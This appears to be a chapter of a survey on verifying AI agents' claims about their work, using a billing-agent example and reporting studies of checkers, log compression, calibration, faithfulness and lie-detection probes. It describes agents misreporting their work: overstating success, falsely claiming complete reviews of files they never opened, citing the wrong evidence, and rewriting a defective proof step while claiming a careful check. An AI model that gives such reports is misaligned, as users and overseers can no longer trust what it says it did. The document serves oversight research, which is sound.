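Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on the phone tasks with and without the ability to query files and databases. Without these queries, it reached a verdict on fewer runs and passed less correct work. Its false-accept rate did not rise because VeriCUA, unlike a checker that must always answer, returns "unresolved" when its evidence is insufficient.

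These results come from unusually open environments. On the phone tasks, the checker had full administrative access to a simulated phone and could read every data store that the benchmark's scoring used. The benchmark's scores were treated as correct, but they can also contain mistakes.

A checker that sees only the screen needs rules about what a screenshot can prove. In *EchoPath* (2026), a model compares screenshots taken before and after each action. Its instructions allow it to report success only if the expected result is directly visible or proven by other evidence, and forbid it from relying on indirect signs, such as an icon indicating that a program is running. *ComponentBench* (2026) checks the committed result, so if a task requires clicking "Apply" or "Save", selecting the correct option is not enough.

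Reading the state takes more effort than looking at a screenshot, so a checker can begin with screenshots. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the final screenshot and then looks at earlier ones. If the screenshots are inconclusive, it runs commands or operates the computer to look for evidence they do not show.

### Verdicts on a shortened log

The checker may also receive less than the full log. A harness may group several tool calls into one higher-level action, hand part of the task to another agent, or compress the earlier history to save space. Two runs with different full logs can then give the checker the same input.

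In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had seven models judge the same runs in full and in reduced form. A correct verdict on the full log became wrong or disappeared on the reduced one in 31.0% of cases when they hid a group of tool calls behind a single action, 30.9% when they hid work as if another agent had done it, and 20.3% when they replaced the earlier history with a marker. The marker did not summarize the history, so the last result does not show how well a written summary would preserve the verdict. A summary could preserve more of the evidence or, if inaccurate, mislead the checker.

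Restoring the hidden part of the log recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but some verdicts were unstable and came back without it. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same reduced log recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts, while adding the exact missing record recovered 73.6% to 82.5%.

When researchers hid groups of tool calls, the judge's instructions affected how it failed. When asked directly for a verdict, the judge gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases it had previously judged correctly and no verdict in 0.7%. When it first had to decide whether the visible evidence was sufficient, it gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. The second set of instructions led to more failures in total, but fewer that would mislead a user.

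Neither instruction eliminated false accepts. On two safety benchmarks, the direct judge, without the full log, passed 41.3% of the bad runs that it had correctly rejected with the full log. The figure was 29.4% for the judge that first assessed its evidence. A harness that shortens its logs should therefore keep the originals and give the checker a way to retrieve them.

### Camera frames and physical outcomes

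A robot's checker often has to work from camera frames. *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies sixteen simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to remember earlier events. In one type, the robot has to press a button after an object has passed a certain number of times. A model writes down what has happened, and separate software compares each claim with the camera frames, then accepts, corrects or rejects it, or defers it until evidence appears.

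Liu and colleagues found that the model sometimes reported a button press when presses usually occurred, without evidence that one had happened. Deferring such claims raised the success rate on one button task from 57% to 84%. The checker infers a press when the button disappears from view under the robot's gripper. If the gripper covered the button without pressing it, the frames might look the same, and the checker would then accept a false claim.

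In other cases the frames contained the answer but the model could not extract it. Even after training on 1,600 episodes, the model did no better than chance at recognising whether a stroke curved clockwise or counterclockwise. A simple calculation from object positions in the frames gave the answer, and using it in place of the model's claim raised success on one route-tracing task from 3% to 99%. Better processing can fix this kind of failure. If the camera never captured the relevant difference, it would need to be moved or supplemented with another sensor.

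A simulator holds the full state, so it can determine exactly whether an episode succeeded. In a real kitchen or warehouse, someone has to find out what happened before they can measure how often the checker is wrong. If the camera is the only source of evidence, the checker's false-accept rate is unknown, because measuring it requires better information about the state than the checker has.

### Obtaining the missing evidence for the refunds

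Claim (c) in the billing agent's work report is that the payment provider has refunded the three affected customers. Suppose the log contains three refund requests, each with the reply "accepted" from the provider. The provider may have paid all three refunds, it may still be processing them, or one may have failed because the customer's account is closed. The log is the same in each case, so it cannot show whether the claim is true.

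The company can query its own billing database to check which customers it charged twice and whether there were three of them. To verify the refunds, it needs evidence from the provider.

One remedy is instrumentation, which means adding software that records or reads the state for the checker. If the provider offers read-only access to its records, the company could give that access to the harness, which would look up each original charge and check the amount refunded, the recipient and the current status. Instrumentation can also add information to the log. Huang points out that ordinary logs do not record where each piece of data came from, and that adding this information would let a checker check rules about where customer data may go.

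Instrumentation takes work to build and maintain. Wei and colleagues needed an average of 17.7 queries and checks per application. When they tested their checkers on 450 simple tasks, they traced disagreements on 76 of them to errors in the checkers, and their automatic process repaired 68 of these. Reading the state can also change it. Sun and colleagues limit their checker to an approved list of read commands, and it reads the phone's clipboard last because reading the clipboard disturbs the screen.

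The provider may instead be able to send a receipt for each completed refund. The receipt has to reach the harness through a channel the agent cannot write to, because a confirmation copied into the agent's work report is still only the agent's claim. VeriCUA similarly treats the agent's completion message as a claim to investigate, and requires an observation of the task's state before it marks a requirement as met.

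A receipt is useful only if the provider sends it when the refund has gone through and not otherwise. A receipt sent as soon as the provider accepts the request adds nothing to what the log already shows. Even a receipt for a completed refund relies on the provider's records being correct. It also may not show that the money has reached the customer's bank account, because the bank holds that information.

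Checking again later can distinguish situations that look the same now. *EchoPath* has a "pending" status for operations that are still settling, and the harness could give refunds a similar status and query the provider again after the usual processing time. The harness would have to keep the task open after the agent stops, and the company should not tell customers in the meantime that they have their money. The harness also needs a rule for evidence that never arrives. In GAMMA, an episode still waiting for evidence at its step limit counts as a failure, which could include cases where the robot did the step correctly but the camera missed it.

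Delaying a check can also change its result. If the provider completes a refund on Monday and reverses it on Thursday, a check on Friday finds no refund. The company therefore has to decide whether to require that the refund took place or that it is still in effect on a given date.

The verdict on claim (c) should be unresolved until better evidence arrives. Somebody then has to deal with the unresolved cases. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, VeriCUA left 18% to 30% of runs undecided, and its verdicts on the rest were correct 88.7% to 95.1% of the time. An employee can check three refunds by logging in to the provider's website, but if there are thousands a month, the company would probably do better to build the connection.

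The harness can also prompt the agent to narrow its claim to "The provider has accepted three refund requests." The checker can confirm this claim from the log, and the user then knows that the refunds themselves still need checking.

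## Checking what an agent reports about its own work and reasoning

An agent usually reports its work in a few paragraphs of prose that mix claims about commands, files, results, causes and its own diligence. The log is often enough to confirm or refute the claims about what the agent did, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent understood, how sure it was, or why it acted.

### Matching each claim to a record

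The checker first splits the agent's report into claims that can be true or false independently. "I fixed the date bug and all tests pass" contains two. For each claim, the checker then looks for a record that would show whether it is true. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which every proposed claim comes with the location of its source, such as the field in a budget file that holds a savings goal. Software fetches the content there. If the claim is an exact value, the software compares it with the stored one. If the claim interprets a passage, a model that sees only the claim and the passage judges whether the passage supports the claim. In the paper's example, the system rejects the claim that an agent emailed a report because it cannot retrieve the cited source.

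The record also has to be about the same thing as the claim. Claim (a) in the billing agent's report is that the test suite ran and all tests passed. Suppose the log contains a test command and the result "212 passed". The checker still has to match three things:

- **Object.** The command has to have run the whole suite, not just one folder of it.
- **Conditions.** If the tests used a stand-in for the payment provider, they don't show that the code works with the real one.
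- **Time.** If the agent edited the code after the tests, the result applies to an earlier version.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes real examples of each mismatch from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. One agent edited a list on a settings page but said it had changed a different part of the interface, the one the user had asked about. Another tested a plugin with a mock client and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. A third reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version.

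If everything matches, the verdict is "supported" or "contradicted", depending on the record. If the record is missing or does not cover the claim, the verdict is "unresolved".

Claims about "every" action need more evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy, which covers emails with attachments, requires an approval on the authorization server before sending. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email is enough to contradict the claim. The server's log is missing for the hour when another email was sent, so the verdict on that email is unresolved.

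To support the claim, the checker would need to find an approval for every email and know that it had found every email. The agent's own log cannot show that the list of emails is complete, because the agent may have sent emails it did not log. The mail gateway keeps a separate record of deliveries, which the checker can compare with the agent's log. Zhao therefore requires an auditable claim to specify which records would settle it and who writes them. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) similarly fixes the set of expected records, so that the checker can detect a missing record and abstain.

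### Unfaithful reports in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues took one work report from each session in a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and compared its claims with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

A claim can be true and still be unfaithful if it goes further than the records justify. In one session, an agent kept only one summary line from a code checker's output, which showed how many files the tool had checked and that it had made no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors. A later check found a formatting error, but the agent's claim would have been unfounded even if the code had been clean. A checker of agents' claims should therefore assess separately whether a claim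 is true and whether the agent had evidence for it.

The 37.24% may not hold outside this sample, because the sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs. The true share in the sample could be higher, since a report with only unresolved claims did not count as unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues studied what goes wrong using separate cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They collected 395 such claims and classified 339 of them.

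| Type of problem | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented an untested guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent cited a health check of the previous version |

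The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims have more than one problem. Cases that users noticed and agents admitted may differ from those that nobody caught.

The other 56 claims remained unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work. The agents had admitted a problem in these cases too, but an admission is another statement by the agent and does not replace missing code or output.

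A report can be accurate even when the work fails. If the agent with the plugin had written that the mock test passed and that real startup was still unchecked, the report would have been true and the plugin would still have hung. The reverse happened in the session with the miscounted tasks, where the agent correctly created and saved four new task files and only the total in its report was wrong. A test of the final state therefore cannot show that the report is accurate.

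False reports of successful work still cause trouble, because the next person or agent may rely on them. In the miscounting case, the agent also had to correct the total in the project's status file. Across the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes).

### How well a detector finds unfaithful claims

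Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a model judge that extracts the claims in a report and compares them with the earlier records, using the types of problem they had found as a guide. For the baseline, they gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

They scored both with macro-F1. For the "unfaithful" class, for example, precision P is the share of claims labeled unfaithful that are unfaithful, and recall R is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector labels unfaithful. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so a detector that calls every claim faithful scores badly even if most claims are faithful.

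On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98% for unfaithful claims, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%, so its macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

If we treat every claim without an alarm as accepted, FaithDetector accepted 13% of the unfaithful claims (α = 0.13) and 98% of the faithful ones (β = 0.98). The baseline accepted 40% of the unfaithful claims. The scores imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so FaithDetector raised the share of accepted claims that were faithful from roughly 80% with no check to 97%.

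Real use would be harder than this test, which left out the claims that human annotators could not resolve. FaithDetector labels claims only as faithful or unfaithful, so in practice it would have to give unresolved claims one of these labels. The annotations may also share some of the detector's mistakes. In one disagreement, the agent claimed that an installation command created a particular file. The annotators accepted this as the command's normal effect, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

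### Claims to have reviewed everything

In real sessions, it is often unclear what the agent should have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) avoided this problem by giving agents a fixed set of files to review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The agent had to deliver a one-page brief and say how it had scoped its review. Twelve models ran 20 times on each task, except that one model refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

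Software measured coverage from the log. It counted a file as touched if a tool result contained at least one line unique to that file. For runs that left files untouched, a model judge compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of those files.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
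| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left files untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the untouched files. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The standard for touching a file was lenient, and the agent read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of all runs.

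Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, so skipping some could mean missing defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users knew that some files still needed review.

A claim-by-claim check could reject the 409 false claims that a review was complete. But it might pass the 213 reports that did not mention the gap, because every sentence in them could be true. To catch these reports, the requirement has to specify what a report must disclose. The harness can then compare the requested files with those the agent touched and prompt the agent to list any difference.

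In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (agents started by the main agent) and forbade others to. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 without subagents to 195 of 600 with them. However, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

These rates do not necessarily apply to all agent work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behavior. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this explanation.

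### Whether the agent was careful

A log can show that the text of a file reached the model, but not that the model understood it. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in the tool results, and only 1.8% of the time when any of those lines was missing.

Smyth and colleagues studied one such failure by giving a model a single proof with a defective step and asking for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the defective step in its correct form without noting the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found every step justified, although the defective step was the only one in the file without a justification. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text, but the researchers treat this as an interpretation.

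A checker can therefore test only some of what an agent claims when it says "I was careful." The log can show whether the agent opened the files, ran the tests and reread the code after its last edit, but not how well it attended to what it read. The same limit applies to people, as in Zhao's case, where the records can show that an employee approved an email but not what the employee understood when approving it.

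### Stated confidence

An agent may write that it is 95% sure its fix is correct. Testing that number takes many runs, because the outcome of one fix cannot show whether it was right. An agent is calibrated if about 95% of the fixes it rates at 95% are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent produced a fix, a second agent using the same model read the code and estimated the probability that the fix was correct.

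| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct fix receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. All three models were overconfident, and their estimates barely distinguished correct fixes from wrong ones.

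Calibration is the easier problem to fix. A company can record how often fixes with a given estimate turn out to be correct and adjust later estimates to match. For GPT-5.2 Codex, such an adjustment reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But it does not change which fixes receive the higher estimates. With an AUROC of 0.58, the adjusted estimates would be accurate but mostly near 35%, which is little help in deciding which fixes to accept.

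Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. It also seemed to improve the separation for Gemini and Claude, though 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

Other results are somewhat more favorable to stated confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence, but finds the scores useful for ranking cases. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence on long tasks fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, still about twice the 31% success rate. A company would need to measure its own agent on its own tasks before using the agent's stated confidence to decide what a person should review.

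### Stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents often explain their decisions afterwards. Either text may leave out what drove the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a typical example: a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, but the written reasoning does not reveal the hint's influence. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others as evidence of such omissions.

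The paper sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The text must be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer) and necessary (changing it would change the answer). A justification written for an answer the model had already reached could be sufficient without being necessary. The log contains only the original reasoning, so checking necessity requires an experiment that changes the text and tests whether the model's answer changes.

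Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a model's answer becomes available during its reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two models whose internals are open to researchers. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small trained classifier, read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
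- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
- Another model read the written reasoning so far and predicted the answer if the text indicated one.

On easier questions that mostly required recalling facts, the first two methods could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it, while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. On difficult science questions, the predictions improved more gradually as the reasoning continued. On these questions, the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved for DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 0.012 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.417 on the easier ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.227 on the difficult questions and 0.435 on the easier ones. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the problem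 is hard enough to require that reasoning. These were multiple-choice questions, though, so the result may not carry over to agents that use tools.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by their usefulness for prediction. A model might assess whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If the explanation reveals what the first model's decision depends on, the prediction should improve. The researchers express the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

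gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

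But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women. It said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A stated reason is therefore best treated as a prediction that the company can test. If an agent writes that it refused a refund because the purchase was more than 30 days old, the company can rerun the request with a more recent purchase date. As with the manager's remark, it would need to run each version several times. If the agent refuses just as often, the age of the purchase probably did not drive the decision.

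### Readings of internal activations

If the text may not reflect what happened inside the model, the checker can try to read the model's internals. Lindsey (2026) used this approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether models can report on their own internal states. To pass, a report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes. A model may, for example, correctly call itself a transformer only because it was trained to, which would not meet the second requirement. The model must also not have inferred the state from reading its own earlier output.

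Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's activation pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the best settings. They sometimes included details that nobody could verify. The experiment shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but even the best models tested usually failed to report the injected concept correctly.

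Other researchers read the activations directly. They train a probe for lying on examples of honest and dishonest answers. To test it properly, they need cases where they know the model believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many earlier test models did not meet this condition, and they built 13 new ones whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the written reasoning. They tested four detectors: two probes, a judge that reads the reasoning, and a classifier that uses the probabilities the model assigns to words. When researchers prompted models to lie, all four tended to work better on more capable models. Even so, they conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

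A probe may respond to something that accompanies belief rather than to belief itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a probe for truth may partly measure how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The answers are easy to read but can be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that a related method makes demonstrably false claims about the text the original model was reading, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent. General statements about the topic are more reliable than specific details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that such models often report their own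 knowledge instead of the other model's, and that someone with only the transcript could solve some of the tests used to evaluate them.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a false report that the agent believed. The log is better evidence of which files the agent opened, because a checker can use it to settle the agent's claim without knowing what the agent believed.

### Models available only through an interface

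Many companies use a model through its provider's interface, which returns text but not activations, so they cannot train a probe, query the activations or repeat Lindsey's experiment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares lie detection at different levels of access, and its detectors receive the model's internal state only from the second level up. If the interface also withholds word probabilities, companies cannot use the classifier that needs them. If it hides the written reasoning or returns only a summary, a judge cannot examine the original reasoning.

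The company can still run experiments on inputs and outputs. Mayne and colleagues included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in their prediction test. A company can also measure calibration from the agent's estimates and results alone. These methods show how reliable an agent's statements are on average, but not whether a particular statement reflects what happened inside the model, since different internal processes can produce the same text.

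A provider could run a probe itself and send the company the result. The company would then have more evidence, but it would have to trust the provider's reading and the provider's account of how often the probe is wrong.

### The call sites in the billing service

Claim (d) in the billing agent's report is that the agent carefully examined every relevant call site. To check this, the company first has to decide which call sites are relevant. Suppose a search of the code finds 14 places that call the function that sends charges. The search may miss calls that the program constructs while running, so a programmer may need to confirm the list.

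The harness can then look for each of the 14 listed call sites in the tool results, including those of any subagents. If the complete log contains only 11, it contradicts claim (d). If it contains all 14, together with the surrounding code, the checker can confirm that the agent opened all of them.

The company still doesn't know whether the agent examined all 14 carefully. Written reasoning that covers all of them would be some evidence that it did, and reasoning that covers only two would be a good reason to look again, but neither would be conclusive. If the agent said it was 95% sure, that would add little unless the company knew how often similar statements had been correct.

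The company can instead ask the agent to write an entry for each call site, in which it states whether a repeated request could cause a second charge there and quotes the code that prevents it. The company can also require a test that sends the same request twice. The harness can check that all 14 entries exist, the quoted code is in the current version, and the tests pass. An entry may still be wrong, but a programmer can check it against the code without knowing how carefully the agent worked.

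## Judgements of quality that have no agreed right answer

Claim (e) in the billing agent's work report is that the new code is clear and easy to maintain. The company's programmers may disagree about this even with the complete log and every file. Part of the claim is factual but takes a long time to observe, part is too vague to test as written, and part depends on preferences that vary among competent programmers.

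### Three reasons a quality claim stays open

"Easy to maintain" implies that programmers will be able to change the code quickly and without adding bugs. The company could test this by timing the next ten changes, or by having one group of programmers make a change to the old code and another group make the same change to the new code. Those results don't exist yet when the agent stops, so, as with the refunds, there is a true answer but the checker lacks the evidence to determine it.

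The word "clear" has a different problem, because the claim does not specify who has to find the code clear or how clear it has to be. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls an instruction ambiguous if it gives too little information to pick one interpretation, and vague if it does not indicate where to draw the line. In its example of ambiguity, raters decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch rater may hear a slur from the Second World War.

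Claim (e) is ambiguous because the reader could be the programmer who built the billing service or somebody who joins next year. It is vague because nobody has set a limit on how long that reader may take. The company can fix both problems by requiring, for example, that a programmer new to the service be able to find, within 15 minutes, the code that prevents a second charge.

Suppose two experienced programmers accept the same definition and have seen the same timings. One prefers a single 60-line function because the whole payment is visible in one place. The other prefers six short functions because each can have its own test. They agree on all the facts about both versions but weigh the advantages differently, and no log, query or experiment would show that either is wrong. Here, "subjective" refers only to disagreements of this kind.

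To tell which problem it has, the company can ask what would end the disagreement. If timings would end it, the programmers disagree about a fact. If a better definition would satisfy both of them, the requirement was vague. The company could also end any disagreement by decree, for instance by ruling that code is clear if no function exceeds 30 lines, but the programmer who prefers the long function could object that this rule defines "short" rather than "clear".

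Agreement among human raters roughly indicates how much room there is for legitimate disagreement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.967 between pairs of its nine raters. When people agree this closely, differences of taste are unlikely to explain why a model judge disagrees with them. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about 25% of the items. But low agreement does not prove that a question is subjective, since careless raters and vague instructions also produce it.

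### Measurable stand-ins

A harness can't test a claim like (e) directly, so its builders often replace it with something measurable. They might use a style checker (a program that enforces rules about naming, layout and length), a rubric (a list of criteria that a person or a model scores one by one), or a reader test, such as the 15-minute search for the code that prevents a second charge.

If the company uses a style checker, its case for claim (e) has two steps:

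1. The new code passes the style checker.
2. Code that passes the style checker is clear and easy to maintain.

The harness verifies only step 1, and the company assumes step 2. An agent could name every variable in the approved format and still choose names that mislead the reader. The style checker would correctly pass this code, because its rules do not cover what names mean.

A reader test is closer to the original claim but still doesn't establish it, because the test shows only that these readers answered this question in the time allowed. Someone who quickly finds the code that prevents a second charge might still break it when adding a new payment method.

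The company can test part of step 2. Over a year, it can record how long changes take in code that passed the style checker and in code that failed. If there is no difference, the style checker is a poor predictor of maintenance work. This works because the time a change takes is a fact. For the part of "clear" that depends on preference, the company can only compare the style checker's results with people's ratings, and it has to choose which people to ask.

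Making a requirement precise can also make it worse. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a guideline that labels a comment derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one correct label, but the results will be misleading if the list is poor.

### How many judgement calls reduce to fixed checks

Some engineers reply that most apparent judgement calls do not need a judge. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a catalogue of 69 kinds of agent task in areas including law, finance, medicine and software, each with a gate that applies a fixed rule and uses no model. They read through the catalogue's purpose-built checkers and found that each one turns any subjective-sounding requirement into a condition that a program can compute.

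| Requirement | What the gate computes |
|---|---|
| The objective is measurable | It has a numeric target, a unit and a deadline in date format |
| The prose is readable | Sentences average at most 25 words |
| The runbook is complete | Seven required headings are present, each with content beneath it |
| The privacy policy is complete | Six required disclosure phrases appear in the text |

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that people should exercise judgement when writing the condition to be checked, since they do so only once and others can inspect the result, whereas a model judge makes a new judgement on every attempt. A critic can also propose a different threshold for a fixed condition.

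The conditions in these examples differ in how much they leave out. An objective with a number, a unit and a date is measurable in roughly the ordinary sense, so this rule mostly makes a vague requirement precise. The privacy rule is only as good as its list of six phrases. A lawyer can review the list, but a text search cannot detect whether the policy uses a phrase to promise something or to deny it. An earlier version of the runbook gate passed a document that had all seven headings and nothing under them. The current rule requires content under the headings, but checking that content exists does not show whether the instructions would work.

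Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves call the readability rule only a proxy. It would pass short sentences in a confusing order and fail a well-organised text that averages 27 words per sentence.

The reply therefore works well for requirements that were only vague. If competent readers disagree, a fixed rule applies one view consistently, which may be useful but does not show that the view is right. The catalogue also cannot show what share of users' requirements could be reduced this way, because it contains tasks for which its authors managed to write a gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that some requirements cannot be reduced and allow a model judge for those.

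### What one label per item hides

Before using a model judge, a company normally compares the judge's verdicts with human ratings. Usually, each rater must choose a single label for each item, which researchers call forced choice. The most common choice becomes the item's "gold label", and the judge's accuracy is the share of items to which it gives the gold label.

Suppose ten programmers rate the billing fix. Six choose "clear", four choose "unclear", and the model judge returns "clear". The gold label is "clear", so the judge scores 100% on this item, while a programmer picked at random has a 60% chance of matching the label. The judge therefore seems more accurate than the programmers, although nobody has shown that the four who chose "unclear" were mistaken.

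If a company has 100 items on which ten raters split six to four, and its judge always sides with the majority, the judge's reported accuracy is 100%. Yet a randomly picked rater would disagree with the judge on 40 of the 100 items on average. The reported accuracy would be the same if every vote had been ten to none.

The gold label can also make a judge look worse than it is. If "unclear" is correct under a reasonable reading of the instructions, a judge that returns "unclear" has answered acceptably but is scored as wrong when the gold label is different. In a 2024 paper, Guerdan and colleagues ran a simulation that counted an answer as correct if it fitted any reasonable interpretation. By that standard, scoring against gold labels understated performance, and the error grew with the share of items that had more than one correct answer.

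One improvement is to keep the distribution of ratings, which here is 0.6 "clear" and 0.4 "unclear". The company can then run each candidate judge ten times on the same item. Suppose judge A returns "clear" all ten times and judge B returns it six times. Both have "clear" as their most common answer, so a comparison of majority labels gives them the same score. The mean squared difference from the human distribution separates them:

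- Judge A: ((1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)²) / 2 = 0.16
- Judge B: ((0.6 − 0.6)² + (0.4 − 0.4)²) / 2 = 0

Judge B's answers split the same way as the programmers', so the company could use that variation to identify code that needs a human decision. It could not do this with Judge A's answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also uses the distribution of human labels as its target, on the grounds that variation among them is not necessarily noise.

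Even the full distribution of forced choices doesn't show whether raters thought more than one label was reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking each rater to select every label that could reasonably apply, a selection they call a response set. The table shows two groups of ten programmers who would give the same forced-choice result, assuming that those who find both labels reasonable split evenly when forced to pick one.

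| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only "clear" reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Consider only "unclear" reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Consider both reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Forced-choice result, "clear" to "unclear" | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| Share who consider "unclear" reasonable | 40% | 80% |

Suppose the company wants a person to review any code that at least half of the raters could reasonably call unclear. That person should review the code rated by group 2 but not the code rated by group 1, but the company cannot distinguish the two cases from the forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right. Adding an "either" option would be enough here. Group 1 would then split 6–0–4 between "clear", "either" and "unclear", and group 2 would split 2–8–0.

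This loss of information distorts a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge, like most of group 2, rates both labels as reasonable but always picks "unclear" when it has to choose one. Its answer is scored as wrong because it doesn't match the gold label. Another judge that rates only "clear" as reasonable gets full marks, although it misses a doubt that eight of the ten programmers share.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. Forced-choice validation, the usual method, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight models, forced-choice validation ranked the best judge of toxic comments seventh. On some tasks, though, it still selected the best judge.

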